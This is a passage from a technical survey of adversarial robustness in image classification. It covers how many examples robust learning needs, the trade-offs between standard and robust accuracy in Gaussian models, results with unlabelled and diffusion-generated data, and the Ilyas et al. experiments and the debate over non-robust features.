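then the average robust accuracy is at most about 50%, which a classifier can get by always predicting the same class. With σ proportional to d^(1/4), the bound is of order ε²√d / ln d, so the two results differ only by the logarithm and constant factors.

The proof looks at the data from the learner's side. After n examples, the most the learner can know about μ is a normal distribution centred at

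m = n/(n + σ²) × (the average of y·x in the training set)

To the learner, new examples of the two classes look like Gaussian clouds centred at m and -m. With little data, the entries of m are small. If every entry is at most ε in absolute value, the adversary can subtract ym from each input, which centres both clouds at zero. The inputs then contain no information the learner can use, so any classifier it produces is right half the time on average.

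One perturbation per class is enough because m depends only on the training data. The adversary doesn't need to know the learning algorithm or look at the input. The logarithm appears because every entry of m must fit within the budget, and the largest of d normal draws is about √(2 ln d) times their standard deviation. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the same argument covers a change in the data distribution. An adversary who can move the class means by ε before the test, but can't alter individual inputs, does the same damage.

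They also see this result as an instance of transfer, since the perturbation fools every algorithm, but the algorithms all share a training set. In the case with d = 10,000, suppose a second classifier is trained on a different training example. The attack that brings the first classifier's accuracy close to zero at ε = 0.5 leaves the second's at 99.98%, because the noise in the two training examples is independent. Szegedy and colleagues found that perturbations transferred between networks trained on different images, so sampling noise alone can't explain the fragility of real networks.

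The bounds describe how the number of examples grows with d, but their constants are loose. For d = 10,000, σ = 5 and ε = 0.5, the lower bound is less than a tenth of an example, so it rules nothing out. Bhagoji and colleagues found the exact lowest loss for any number of examples in a generalised version of the problem. For a given training set, the learner's problem is a Gaussian mixture with means m and -m, and soft-thresholding m is optimal. With the same d, σ and ε, and the entries of μ drawn from N(0, 1), the best learner reaches a robust accuracy of only about 57% from one example. It needs five examples to reach 99%, about half as many as averaging needs.

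*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data*, a paper from 2020, extends the gap between standard and robust learning to more general Gaussian models.

### Binary features and thresholding

How many examples robustness requires depends on details of the data that hardly affect standard accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues showed this with a model in which every feature is +1 or -1. Feature i equals yθᵢ with probability 1/2 + τ and -yθᵢ otherwise, where θᵢ is an unknown sign. The bias τ shrinks as d^(-1/4), and one example is again enough for standard accuracy.

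With d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, a single example gives the correct sign for about 6,000 of the 10,000 weights. The average margin on a new example is 400 with a standard deviation of 98, so the accuracy is about 99.998%. But the absolute weights add up to 10,000, so a budget of 0.04 is enough to remove the average margin. If the learner knew every θᵢ, the linear classifier's average margin would be 2,000, and removing it would take a budget of 0.2. Schmidt and colleagues proved that learning a robust linear classifier takes on the order of ε²d / ln d examples. For budgets near τ, this is about √d / ln d, as in the Gaussian model.

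A slightly non-linear classifier avoids the problem. It rounds each input number to the nearer of +1 and -1, then applies the weights. A perturbation smaller than 1 can't change the sign of any feature, so rounding undoes the attack. With rounding, the classifier learned from one example has a robust accuracy of 99.998% for every ε below 1.

The strong feature x₁ in the shifted-Gaussian model is robust for the same reason. In the binary model, all the features are weak, and each is non-robust if the classifier uses its raw value and the budget exceeds 2τ = 0.2. The sign of the same feature is robust, so robustness depends partly on which function the classifier computes from the data. Thresholding Gaussian features doesn't make them robust, because many of their values lie close to any threshold.

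### Experiments on images in 2018

Schmidt and colleagues compared these predictions with experiments on three image collections: MNIST's handwritten digits, SVHN's photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They trained networks on subsets of different sizes, with and without adversarial training, and recorded the best accuracy for each size and attack budget.

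On all three datasets, models needed many more examples to reach a given robust accuracy than to reach the same standard accuracy. SVHN was the most informative because it has more than 600,000 training images. Its standard accuracy stopped improving well before its robust accuracy did.

MNIST images are almost black and white, so the binary model suggests that thresholding should help. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of a network with a fixed one that approximately thresholds each pixel. The network then needed far fewer examples to become robust. Even with standard training, it came close to the best robust accuracy then available at ε = 0.1. The original network could have learned such a layer, so building it in helped only because the network no longer had to learn it from limited data. On CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values, thresholding made no significant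 difference.

The clearest sign of too little data came from adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where the network classified nearly all its training images correctly under attack but only 47% of test images. That 47% was the best published result at the time. The network's accuracy on unmodified test images was about 87%. On MNIST, robust test accuracy was around 90%, close to robust training accuracy.

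A large gap between training and test accuracy shows that the network fitted patterns specific to the training set, but another method might still do better with the same images. Schmidt and colleagues noted that the lower bound concerns algorithms that work for most values of μ, and that an algorithm with suitable prior information could need fewer examples. Real images might also have less noise relative to their signal than the Gaussian model assumes.

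### How fast the error falls

Dan, Wei and Ravikumar obtained a more precise result in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, without assuming low noise or equal variances. Let s be the number inside Φ in the best attainable robust accuracy. The learner's excess error, meaning its robust error above the lowest one possible, is then of order

exp(-s²/2) · d/n

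apart from lower-order factors. They proved that a practical algorithm achieves this rate and that no algorithm can do better on all distributions with the same s.

The formula for standard learning is the same, except that s comes from the best standard accuracy and is therefore larger. Halving the excess error takes twice as many examples in both cases, but the robust learner has a larger excess error with the same number of examples. In the earlier example with 901 features and ε = 0.2, s is 3.61 without an adversary and 1.80 with one, so the robust learner would need about exp((13 - 3.24)/2), or 130, times as many examples to reach the same excess error. For an ℓ2 adversary and equal variances, Dan and colleagues found that this factor is a modest constant if ε is at most about 1/‖μ‖₂ but can grow exponentially with d when ε and the means are large.

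Their algorithm also corrects a defect in plain averaging. With unlimited data, averaging y·x gives the weights μ, which are best for standard accuracy but not always for robust accuracy. The new algorithm estimates μ and Σ and puts the estimates into the formula for the optimal robust classifier. One of their simulations uses 50 features, each with variance 1. The first has mean 1.1, and the others have mean 0.1, which equals the budget. As the amount of data grows, averaging levels off at a robust accuracy of about 80.1%, while the new algorithm approaches the optimum of 84.1%.

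### Unlabelled data

Labelling many more examples is expensive because people usually have to do it. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, 2019) and Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, 2019) showed that most of the extra examples don't need labels. Both groups used self-training. They trained a classifier on the labelled data, used it to predict labels for the rest, and then trained a second classifier on those predictions.

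This works in the Gaussian model because the first classifier is already accurate, though not robust. Uesato and colleagues proved that one labelled example and on the order of ε²√d unlabelled ones give 99% robust accuracy. In the example with d = 10,000, guesses based on the single labelled example are right 99.996% of the time, so ten unlabelled examples are practically as good as ten labelled ones. Even if a third of the guesses are wrong, the average of y·x keeps a third of its signal, and the learner can compensate with roughly nine times as many examples.

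Carmon and colleagues tested this on SVHN at ε = 4/255. With 73,000 labelled images, robust accuracy was 75.3%. Adding 531,000 images without their labels raised it to 86.0%, and with their labels, the same images raised it only to 86.4%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, adding 500,000 unlabelled images from a larger collection brought robust accuracy to 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for the strongest earlier method that used only the original training set. Popular ways of augmenting the existing images improved standard accuracy but hardly helped robustness.

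Uesato and colleagues explain why labels matter so little by dividing the robust error into mistakes on unperturbed images and predictions that change under attack. The second part was larger in adversarially trained networks, and measuring it requires no labels. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, robust accuracy was 32.5%. It rose to 54.1% with 32,000 unlabelled images and to 55.5% when those images had labels. The unlabelled images therefore gave 94% of the improvement. (The paper gives a figure above 97%, which matches the ratio of the two final accuracies instead.)

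The extra images have to be relevant. Carmon and colleagues proved for the Gaussian model that if only half the unlabelled examples contain any signal, the learner needs twice as many relevant ones, and so four times as many in total. Uesato and colleagues saw the problem in practice when enlarging their set of web images from 200,000 to 500,000 lowered robust accuracy from 53.4% to 49.0% under their strongest attack. They attributed the drop to more images from outside the ten classes. Carmon and colleagues had trained their filter to recognise such images, and they did gain from using 500,000.

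### Generated data

More recent work uses artificial images from diffusion models, which learn to generate pictures by removing noise. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, compare results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks:

| Generated images | Network | Training epochs | Robust accuracy |
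|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wide ResNet-34 | 200 | 55.3% |
| 1 million | Wide ResNet-28 | 400 | 63.4% |
| 1 million | Wide ResNet-28 | 800 | 64.0% |
| 20 million | Wide ResNet-28 | 2,400 | 67.3% |
| 20 million | Vision transformer | 500 | 66.4% |
| 50 million | Vision transformer | 2,000 | 71.3% |

The networks and the length of training also change between rows, so the images may not account for the whole 16-point gain. With a million images, doubling the training time added only 0.6 points, which suggests that training time accounts for little of the gain.

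These gains complicate the explanation that CIFAR-10 is too small. The diffusion models learned only from the 50,000 real images in the CIFAR-10 training set, so their output can't contain information about the ten classes that those images lack. The original images must therefore have contained enough information for a robust accuracy of at least 71%, but earlier methods failed to extract it. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues also covers a learner that trains an image generator and then a classifier. A diffusion model may supply the sort of prior information that they thought could help, by favouring some ways of filling the gaps between training images over others.

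Huang and colleagues found further evidence for this by training classifiers to match the diffusion model's internal representation of each image as well as its label. Without any generated images, this raised robust accuracy from 55.3% to 57.7% and standard accuracy from 84.6% to 89.2%. With 50 million generated images, it raised robust accuracy from 71.3% to 72.0%.

More data may not close the rest of the gap. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites an earlier study in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose with network and dataset size but levelled off near 90%. This was partly because some of the attacked images also fooled people, so their original labels were no longer clearly correct.

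## Must a robust classifier be less accurate?

Adversarial training has usually lowered standard accuracy on photographs. For some data distributions, such as the shifted-Gaussian model, every robust classifier must lose some standard accuracy. Nobody has established how much of the loss on standard image datasets comes from the data distribution and how much from the training methods, but better methods, larger networks and more training data have already removed a large part of it.

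### Accuracies measured in 2018 and since

Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several ℓ∞ budgets and tested each network against the budget it was trained for:

| Training budget | Standard accuracy | Loss against standard training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 2.6 points | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 5.7 points | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 12.6 points | 41.9% |

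Standard training gave 92.2% standard accuracy but 0% robust accuracy at 8/255. Training on an equal mixture of perturbed and ordinary images didn't avoid the trade-off. Compared with training on perturbed images alone, it raised standard accuracy at 8/255 to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.6%. On MNIST, adversarial training with a budget of 0.1 didn't reduce standard accuracy, which was 99.4%, compared with 99.3% for standard training. Standard accuracy fell noticeably only at a budget of 0.3, to 97.4%.

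Both accuracies have risen greatly since then. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, tests models with AutoAttack and accepts results from attacks designed for a particular model. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 adversarially trained models in RobustBench's rankings with standard ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 has a standard accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.3%. It is more accurate on unperturbed images than the standard network of 2018, but the best standard model now reaches 99.5%, so the robust model makes about 13 times as many errors on these images.

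These two models differ in more than their training. For 41 of the CIFAR-10 models, Bunzel found a published standard accuracy for the same architecture, and adversarial training had lowered accuracy by 7.9 points on average. There is no such figure for the most robust model. The model that comes closest to 99.5%, at 95.2%, combines a robust classifier with a non-robust one.

The loss is larger on harder datasets. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the most robust model has a standard accuracy of 78.8% and a robust accuracy of 62.1% at 4/255. All 30 ImageNet models have an exact match, and their average loss is 8.5 points. The matched comparison is less reliable for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The most robust model there has a standard accuracy of 75.1%, which Bunzel reports as 20.2 points below its match. But that gap is the difference from 95.3%, which Bunzel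 lists as the matched architecture's accuracy on CIFAR-10. A common standard network reaches 80.8% on CIFAR-100, and compared with that the gap would be less than 6 points.

The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, and the best CIFAR-10 network that Huang and colleagues trained in 2026 has a lower robust accuracy, 72.0%. Recent work has still improved the balance between standard and robust accuracy. Huang and colleagues note that some methods for reducing robust overfitting lose standard accuracy when trained on generated images, whereas their own method does not. *Robust Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that beats ordinary adversarial training on both accuracies on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet. Such joint gains would be impossible if the data fixed how much standard accuracy must be lost to gain robust accuracy, and earlier methods had already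 reached that limit.

### When the most accurate classifier is also the most robust

In a two-class Gaussian mixture, one can calculate the unavoidable loss exactly, because formulas exist for both the Bayes-optimal classifier and the optimal robust one. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues found when the two coincide for equally common classes and an ℓ∞ adversary. There has to be a number c, at least as large as ε, such that:

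- every feature with a nonzero weight in the Bayes-optimal classifier has a mean shift of size exactly c, with the same sign as its weight
- every feature with zero weight has a mean shift of size at most c.

Under these conditions, the adversary's best attack shrinks every mean by the same factor, 1 - ε/c, so the direction of the optimal weights doesn't change.

For uncorrelated features, the conditions reduce to the equal-means requirement mentioned earlier, but correlated features can meet them with unequal means. Suppose two features have variance 1, a correlation of 0.5 and mean shifts of 1 and 0.5. The second feature predicts the label on its own but adds nothing once the first is known, so its weight in the Bayes-optimal classifier is zero. The conditions hold with c = 1, and robustness does not reduce standard accuracy for any budget below 1.

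If instead the two features are uncorrelated, the conditions fail. The Bayes-optimal weights are (1, 0.5), with a standard accuracy of 86.8%. At ε = 0.1, the optimal robust weights are (0.9, 0.4), and standard accuracy is only 0.02 percentage points lower. The gap is 0.13 points at ε = 0.2 and 1.1 points at ε = 0.4. At ε = 0.5 the second feature's weight reaches zero, and the gap stays at 2.7 points for all larger values of ε below 1.

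Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues proved that for small budgets the loss is of order ε² at worst. Let s be √(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ), so that the Bayes-optimal accuracy is Φ(s). Then

loss of standard accuracy ≤ Φ( -s + 2Cε²/s ) - Φ( -s )

where C measures how unequal the means are. For d uncorrelated features with variance 1,

C = d - ‖μ‖₁² / ‖μ‖₂²

which is zero if all the means have the same size. The loss grows with the square of ε because the Bayes-optimal weights are at the top of a smooth hill. Robust training turns the weights by an angle roughly proportional to ε, and near the top a small turn hardly changes the height. The upper bound also shrinks exponentially as s² grows, so data that are very easy to classify leave little accuracy to lose.

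Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues conclude that robust classifiers with nearly perfect accuracy are possible in theory when ε is small enough, although practical algorithms rarely produce them. The CIFAR-10 figures from 2018 don't follow the quadratic pattern. Doubling ε from 2/255 to 4/255, and again to 8/255, multiplied the accuracy loss by about 2.2 each time, not by 4 as a quadratic law would predict. The figures alone don't show whether these values of ε are too large for the small-ε result to apply to images, or whether the training methods lost accuracy that an optimal classifier would have kept.

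### Budgets below and above the weak features' means

A quadratic loss seems hard to reconcile with the trade-off theorem for the shifted-Gaussian model, in which a classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. But the two results cover different budgets. The trade-off theorem needs a budget of at least 2η, with which the adversary can reverse every weak feature. The quadratic bound requires, among other things, that

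ε ≤ s² / (2‖Σ⁻¹μ‖₁)

If all the features have variance 1 and the same mean η, the right-hand side is only η/2. In the earlier example, with one feature with mean 2 and 900 with mean 0.1, it is 0.071, which is still too small for the adversary to cancel any feature.

The quadratic bound limits how much standard accuracy the most robust classifier loses, while the trade-off theorem limits how robust a very accurate classifier can be. In the shifted-Gaussian example with p = 0.95 and η = 0.03, the Bayes-optimal classifier has a standard accuracy of 99.95%. At ε = 0.02, reducing the weak features' weights to a third makes the classifier more robust and lowers standard accuracy only to 99.7%. At ε = 0.06, the best option is to use only the strong feature, which lowers standard accuracy by about 5 points. Keeping the Bayes-optimal classifier would avoid that loss but leave robust accuracy at 0.6%.

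Even where the trade-off theorem applies, the loss of standard accuracy can be modest. Its size depends on how well the robust features predict the label by themselves. With p = 0.7, using only the strong feature would lower standard accuracy by 30 points.

### What unequal classes change

An ℓ2 adversary causes no trade-off when both classes are equally common and all variances are equal. Dobriban and colleagues showed in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* that a trade-off appears when one class is more common. The adversary can overturn correct predictions only for examples within ε of the decision boundary, and more of these come from the larger class. The best robust boundary is therefore further from the larger class than the most accurate boundary is, so it misclassifies more of the smaller class. The trade-off remains whatever the training method, amount of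 data or computing power.

In the earlier example, 20% of points have the label +1, ‖μ‖₂ is 1 and ε is 0.5. Moving the threshold from 0.69 to 1.39 raises robust accuracy from 79.2% to 81.4% and lowers standard accuracy from 88.8% to 86.3%. The loss in standard accuracy is concentrated in the rare class, where it drops from 62% to 35%, far more than the average does.

Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues found a stranger effect of imbalance. The Bayes-optimal classifier always becomes more accurate as the classes become less equal, since guessing the common class is right more often. The optimal robust classifier can at first become less accurate on unperturbed data. For uncorrelated features whose means all have the same size, this happens when ε is more than half that size. With a single feature of mean shift 1 and variance 1, and a budget of 0.75, the standard accuracies are:

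| Share of the rarer class | Bayes-optimal classifier | Optimal robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 40% | 84.6% | 80.9% |
| 30% | 86.1% | 77.1% |
| 20% | 88.8% | 80.8% |
| 10% | 93.0% | 90.0% |

The attack leaves so little evidence in the feature that the robust classifier relies mainly on how common each class is. When the rarer class makes up 30% of the data, the classifier recognises only 24% of that class. When the rarer class makes up 10%, the classifier almost always predicts the common class, which is right 90% of the time.

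This kind of imbalance probably doesn't explain the losses on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are all the same size. It could matter more in applications such as medical screening, where one outcome is rare.

### Classes that lie further apart than the budget

All these Gaussian models have overlapping classes. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, objected that standard image datasets don't. For every image, they found the nearest training image with a different label and measured the ℓ∞ distance between the two:

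| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones, such as dogs and birds. Yang and colleagues left out a handful of images that were very noisy or appeared twice with different labels. In every dataset, the remaining images of different classes are more than twice the adversary's budget apart, so an adversary can't change two images of different classes into the same image.

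If the classes of a whole distribution are at least 2r apart, a simple classifier can have perfect standard accuracy and perfect robust accuracy for any perturbation budget below r. It assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible example. An input perturbed by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the classifier labels it correctly. For CIFAR-10, r would be about 0.106, more than three times the usual budget.

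Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off in image classification is not intrinsic. In their view, the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't apply to images, because it assumes weak features with overlapping Gaussian tails and a strong feature that sometimes disagrees with the label. They also built neural networks that were accurate and robust on some of the datasets they studied, to show that networks can represent such classifiers.

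The argument is weakest where it generalizes from a sample to a distribution, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that close pairs of images from different classes must at least be rare, since none turned up in the test sets. But a sample from the shifted-Gaussian model would also contain no close pairs. Among 50,000 examples with 10,000 weak features each, two examples from opposite classes almost always differ greatly in at least one of those features, and the closest such pair is still more than 4 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. The budget in the trade-off theorem is only 0.06, so the classes look well separated even though no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on new data. The effect is weaker for images because neighbouring pixels are correlated, but large distances in a sample still can't rule out a trade-off.

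The classifier in the proof gives every perturbed image its original label, even if the image no longer shows the same thing. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) tested on a small scale whether people still recognise such images, by showing them the attacked CIFAR-10 images that had fooled its best network, which had a robust accuracy of 74%. It estimates that people would also reach the plateau near 90% mentioned earlier. An image can therefore become unrecognisable at a budget of 8/255 without coming close to any real image of another class. This limits how much robust accuracy is worth having on CIFAR-10, but it doesn't show that a classifier must lose standard accuracy to get there.

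### Why a perfect classifier may be out of reach

Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, the training images may not contain enough information to find it. Yang and colleagues found that robust training generalised poorly. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.8% of unperturbed training images but only 83.5% of unperturbed test images, compared with 100% and 93.8% for standard training. Under attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 93.5% on the training images and 43.5% on the test images.

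They then added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to discourage memorisation. On SVHN, the most robust combination reached 94.1% standard accuracy and 62.4% robust accuracy, while standard training with dropout reached 96.7% standard accuracy but had almost no robustness. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the standard accuracy of ordinary adversarial training from 83.5% to 85.2% but slightly lowered its robust accuracy. It improved both measures for TRADES, a variant that penalises changes in the network's output under attack. The robust accuracies come from a ten-step attack weaker than AutoAttack, so they aren't directly comparable with those on RobustBench.

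*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also places the difficulty in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. This agrees with the earlier result that robust learning can need many more examples than standard learning. The paper uses networks whose output can't change faster than the input, which guarantees a minimum robust accuracy that doesn't depend on the strength of any attack.

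A large gap between training and test accuracy doesn't prove that the trade-off is avoidable. In the shifted-Gaussian model, a sufficiently flexible network could also memorise its widely spaced training examples and resist every attack on them, then fail on new examples. More data would not help it beyond the limit in the trade-off theorem. Tsipras and colleagues thought that images might behave like this, because adversarial training improved standard accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on MNIST, but standard networks overtook the robust ones as the training set grew. They also argued that even if a perfect classifier exists for some dataset, today's most accurate models may owe part of their accuracy to non-robust features and would lose that part under robust training.

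However, their experiment only went up to the size of existing datasets, and today's robust models have much higher standard and robust accuracy than those of 2018. At least for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, most of the accuracy loss measured then was avoidable. It is still unknown whether the remaining gap to 99.5% is avoidable too.

Standard training can miss a perfectly accurate and robust classifier when one exists, even with unlimited data. Suppose x₁ always equals the label y, x₂ always equals 0.4y, and the adversary has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.9. The classes are 2 apart, more than twice the budget, so a classifier that uses only x₁ is perfectly robust. But many linear classifiers have perfect standard accuracy, and logistic regression with a small penalty on large weights gives weights in the ratio 1 to 0.4, because both features reduce the loss. With weights (1, 0.4), the margin is 1.16 on every example.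 The adversary can reduce this margin by 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26, so the robust accuracy is zero.

Adversarial training gives x₂ no weight because its mean shift of 0.4 is below the budget. The remaining feature has a margin of 1, and the adversary can remove only 0.9 of it, so the classifier is right on every example, with or without an attack. In this case robustness does not reduce accuracy, but only robust training finds the classifier that is both robust and accurate.

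## Do image datasets contain useful non-robust features?

The Gaussian models assume the data contain features that are useful but easy to reverse. Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues tested this assumption indirectly. They altered training images so that only some kinds of feature still matched the labels, trained networks on the altered images, and tested the networks on ordinary images. The results are strong evidence that standard image datasets contain useful non-robust features. Later experiments showed that adversarial examples can also arise in other ways.

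### Images rebuilt from a robust network's features

If non-robust features in the data make networks vulnerable, standard training on images without them should produce a robust classifier. Ilyas and colleagues first trained a network on CIFAR-10 adversarially, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The last hidden layer of a network turns an image x into a list of numbers g(x), which are the features that the final linear layer uses. For every training image x, they then did the following:

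- They picked another training image at random, whatever its class.
- They changed its pixels in 1,000 steps of gradient descent until its features matched g(x) as closely as possible.
- They gave the resulting image the label of x.

Features that the robust network ignores should stay roughly as they were in the randomly picked image. They then have no link to the new label, so a second network can't learn anything from them. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with the features of a standard network. All the accuracies below are for ordinary test images:

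| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from the standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Standard training on the images rebuilt from the robust network therefore gave a fairly robust classifier. Attacks with up to 2,500 steps lowered its accuracy by at most 2 points, and the results were similar when the second network had a different architecture from the first. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), their reply to critics, the same six researchers concluded that vulnerability can't be an automatic result of any standard component of training, such as the optimiser or the type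 of network, because this classifier was trained with all of them and was still fairly robust.

The classifier is still much less robust than the network whose features it learned from. At ε = 0.25, a version trained on images rebuilt from random noise had a robust accuracy of 77.3% on its training images, 62.5% on test images rebuilt the same way, and 48.3% on ordinary test images. So some of the gap is due to overfitting and some to the difference between rebuilt and ordinary images.

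Other tests found larger gaps. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured a robust accuracy of 12.4% under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Robustness also depended heavily on routine details of training. Randomly flipping and cropping the rebuilt images raised robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 from 8.2% to 19.5%. In a replication in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), a network trained on rebuilt images had a robust accuracy of 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one.

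### Attacked images with new labels

To test whether non-robust features are useful on their own, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only these features matched the labels. They chose a target class for each training image, perturbed the image until a standard network predicted that class, and then relabelled the image as that class. They limited the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation to 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for the larger images of Restricted ImageNet. People hardly notice such changes, so the new images look mislabelled to them.

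In one version the target class was random. In the other it was fixed, so that every image of one class received the label of the next class in the list. A new network trained on these images in the standard way had the following accuracy on ordinary test images with their correct labels:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed and relabelled, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
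| Perturbed and relabelled, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected separately, the networks scored 55% with random targets and 44% with fixed targets. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed targets.

If the perturbations exploited only quirks of the attacked network, the new network would have learned nothing that helps it classify ordinary images. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in ordinary images of the target class.

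The same outcome occurs in the shifted-Gaussian model. If an attack with ε = 0.06 leaves x₁ unchanged in the earlier example (p = 0.95, η = 0.03 and 10,000 weak features), the weak features then have exactly the distribution of the target class, while x₁ matches the new label in only 5% of examples. The best classifier for the relabelled data gives x₁ a negative weight, but it still classifies 99.4% of ordinary examples correctly because the weak features outweigh x₁.

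Similar features occur outside everyday photographs. Mouton and colleagues found them in all kinds of biomedical images.

A feature that is useful on average can still mislead on particular images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images on which adversarially trained networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the difference to non-robust features. The Gaussian example has such cases too: the average of the weak features is wrong in 0.13% of ordinary examples, and x₁ is right in most of those.

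### Why fixed targets are the stronger test

With random targets, robust features can still become weakly correlated with the new labels. Suppose a robust feature f is +1 for cats and -1 for dogs, and the attack can move it by 0.1 towards the new label t. Random relabelling makes the average of t·f(x) zero, and the attack raises it to 0.1. A network could learn this weak but consistent correlation and then use the robust feature on ordinary images.

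Fixed targets prevent this. If every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", the average of t·f(x) is -1 before the attack and -0.9 after it. A network that relied on the feature would learn it with the wrong sign and misclassify ordinary images.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the leak on CIFAR-10 using ten features from a robust linear classifier. Each feature is a weighted sum of pixels, so Goh could calculate exactly how much a perturbation can change it. A linear classifier trained on only these features of the relabelled images scored 23.5% on ordinary test images when the relabelling used random targets, and 6.8% when it used fixed targets.

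Robust features can therefore account for part of the 63.3%. (Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which is the Restricted ImageNet result.) The leak may be larger, because a deep network could pick up robust features that are not simple sums of pixels. But with fixed targets, the score was below the 10% expected from guessing, which would make sense if the classifier had learned the features backwards. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in the fixed-target version. Engstrom and colleagues accepted the measurement and replied that they had designed that version partly to rule out this leak.

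Another check compares the network's predictions with the shifted labels. After training on the fixed-target images, the network assigned ordinary test images to their true class 43.7% of the time and to the next class 16.2% of the time. A network relying on robust features would predict the next class. When Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to compute the perturbations, these figures became 5.8% and 65.5%. Small perturbations rarely change a robust network's prediction, so those images gained few patterns of their new class, and the network trained on them learned from their robust features.

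The fixed-target result also answers the earlier objection, from Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), about sums of a useful robust feature and a useless, easily manipulated one. Engstrom and colleagues point out that the attack would reverse only the useless part, so a network trained on the relabelled images would learn to associate the useful part with the wrong class.

Eric Wallace raised a different concern, that the second network might be learning to imitate the first, as in distillation. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the experiment works even when the two networks have different architectures, so the second can't be copying the first's weights. Copying features is what they claim happens, and it could produce good accuracy only if those features are informative about ordinary images.

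The 43.7% doesn't measure how much an ordinary network relies on non-robust features. In the fixed-target images, the robust features pulled the network towards wrong answers, whereas in normal training both kinds of feature indicate the same label.

### Transfer across five architectures

If adversarial examples transfer because networks use the same non-robust features, architectures that learn these features better should be fooled more often by transferred examples. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures. They trained each one on fixed-target images made with a standard ResNet-50, a common image network, and measured its accuracy on ordinary test images. They also trained each architecture on the original images and recorded how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled it.

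The architectures that learned more from the relabelled images were also fooled more often. The pattern also held when the researchers counted only cases in which the second network predicted the exact class the attacker had chosen. The experiment could have contradicted the explanation, so this result is some evidence for it, though five architectures are a small sample.

### Adversarial examples without useful features

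Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attack can succeed without adding any useful feature. An ordinary targeted attack lowers one network's loss for the target class. Nakkiran's attack also lowers the average loss of ten other networks for the true class:

L(attacked network, x, target class) + average of L(other network, x, true class)

The other networks have the same architecture but different random starting weights. A perturbation that introduced patterns typical of the target class would tend to fool them too. The second term therefore steers the attack towards weaknesses that only the attacked network has.

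Nakkiran tested how well these attacks transferred to newly trained networks, then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both kinds of attack. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255 and the ℓ2 budget 2.5. The last two columns show how often a network trained on the relabelled images assigned ordinary test images to their true class and to the next class:

| Attack | Success on the attacked network | Success on a new network | True class after retraining | Next class after retraining |
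|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

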